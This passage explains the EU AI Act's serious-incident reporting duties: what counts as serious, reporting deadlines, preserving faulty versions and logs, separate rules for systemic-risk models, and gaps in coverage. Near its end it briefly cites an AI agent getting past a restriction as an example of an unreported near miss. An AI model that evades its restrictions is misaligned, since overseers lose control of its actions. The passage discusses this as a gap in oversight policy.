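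A serious incident is one that leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The provider must report it to the national authorities once it has established that the system probably caused it, and within these limits:

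| Type of incident | Latest report after the provider becomes aware |
|---|---|
| Disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement | 2 days |
| Death | 10 days |
| Other serious incidents | 15 days |

The provider may submit an incomplete first report. It must then investigate and correct the problem, but until it has told the authorities, its investigation mustn't alter the system in a way that could obscure the cause. A developer that rolls back quickly should therefore keep a copy of the faulty version and its logs.

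Separate rules cover the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. Their providers must record serious incidents and report them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* found that the EU and China were the only jurisdictions with mandatory incident reporting for general-purpose AI as of July 2025. California added its own requirement that September.

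The deadlines start when the provider becomes aware of an incident, so they don't speed up the discovery of a silent failure. They also don't cover near misses, such as an agent getting past a restriction without causing harm, although these may be the most useful warnings in the first weeks. Developers may be reluctant to volunteer near misses to an authority that can fine them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* notes that industries such as aviation have separate channels for voluntarily reporting problems so that others can learn from them.
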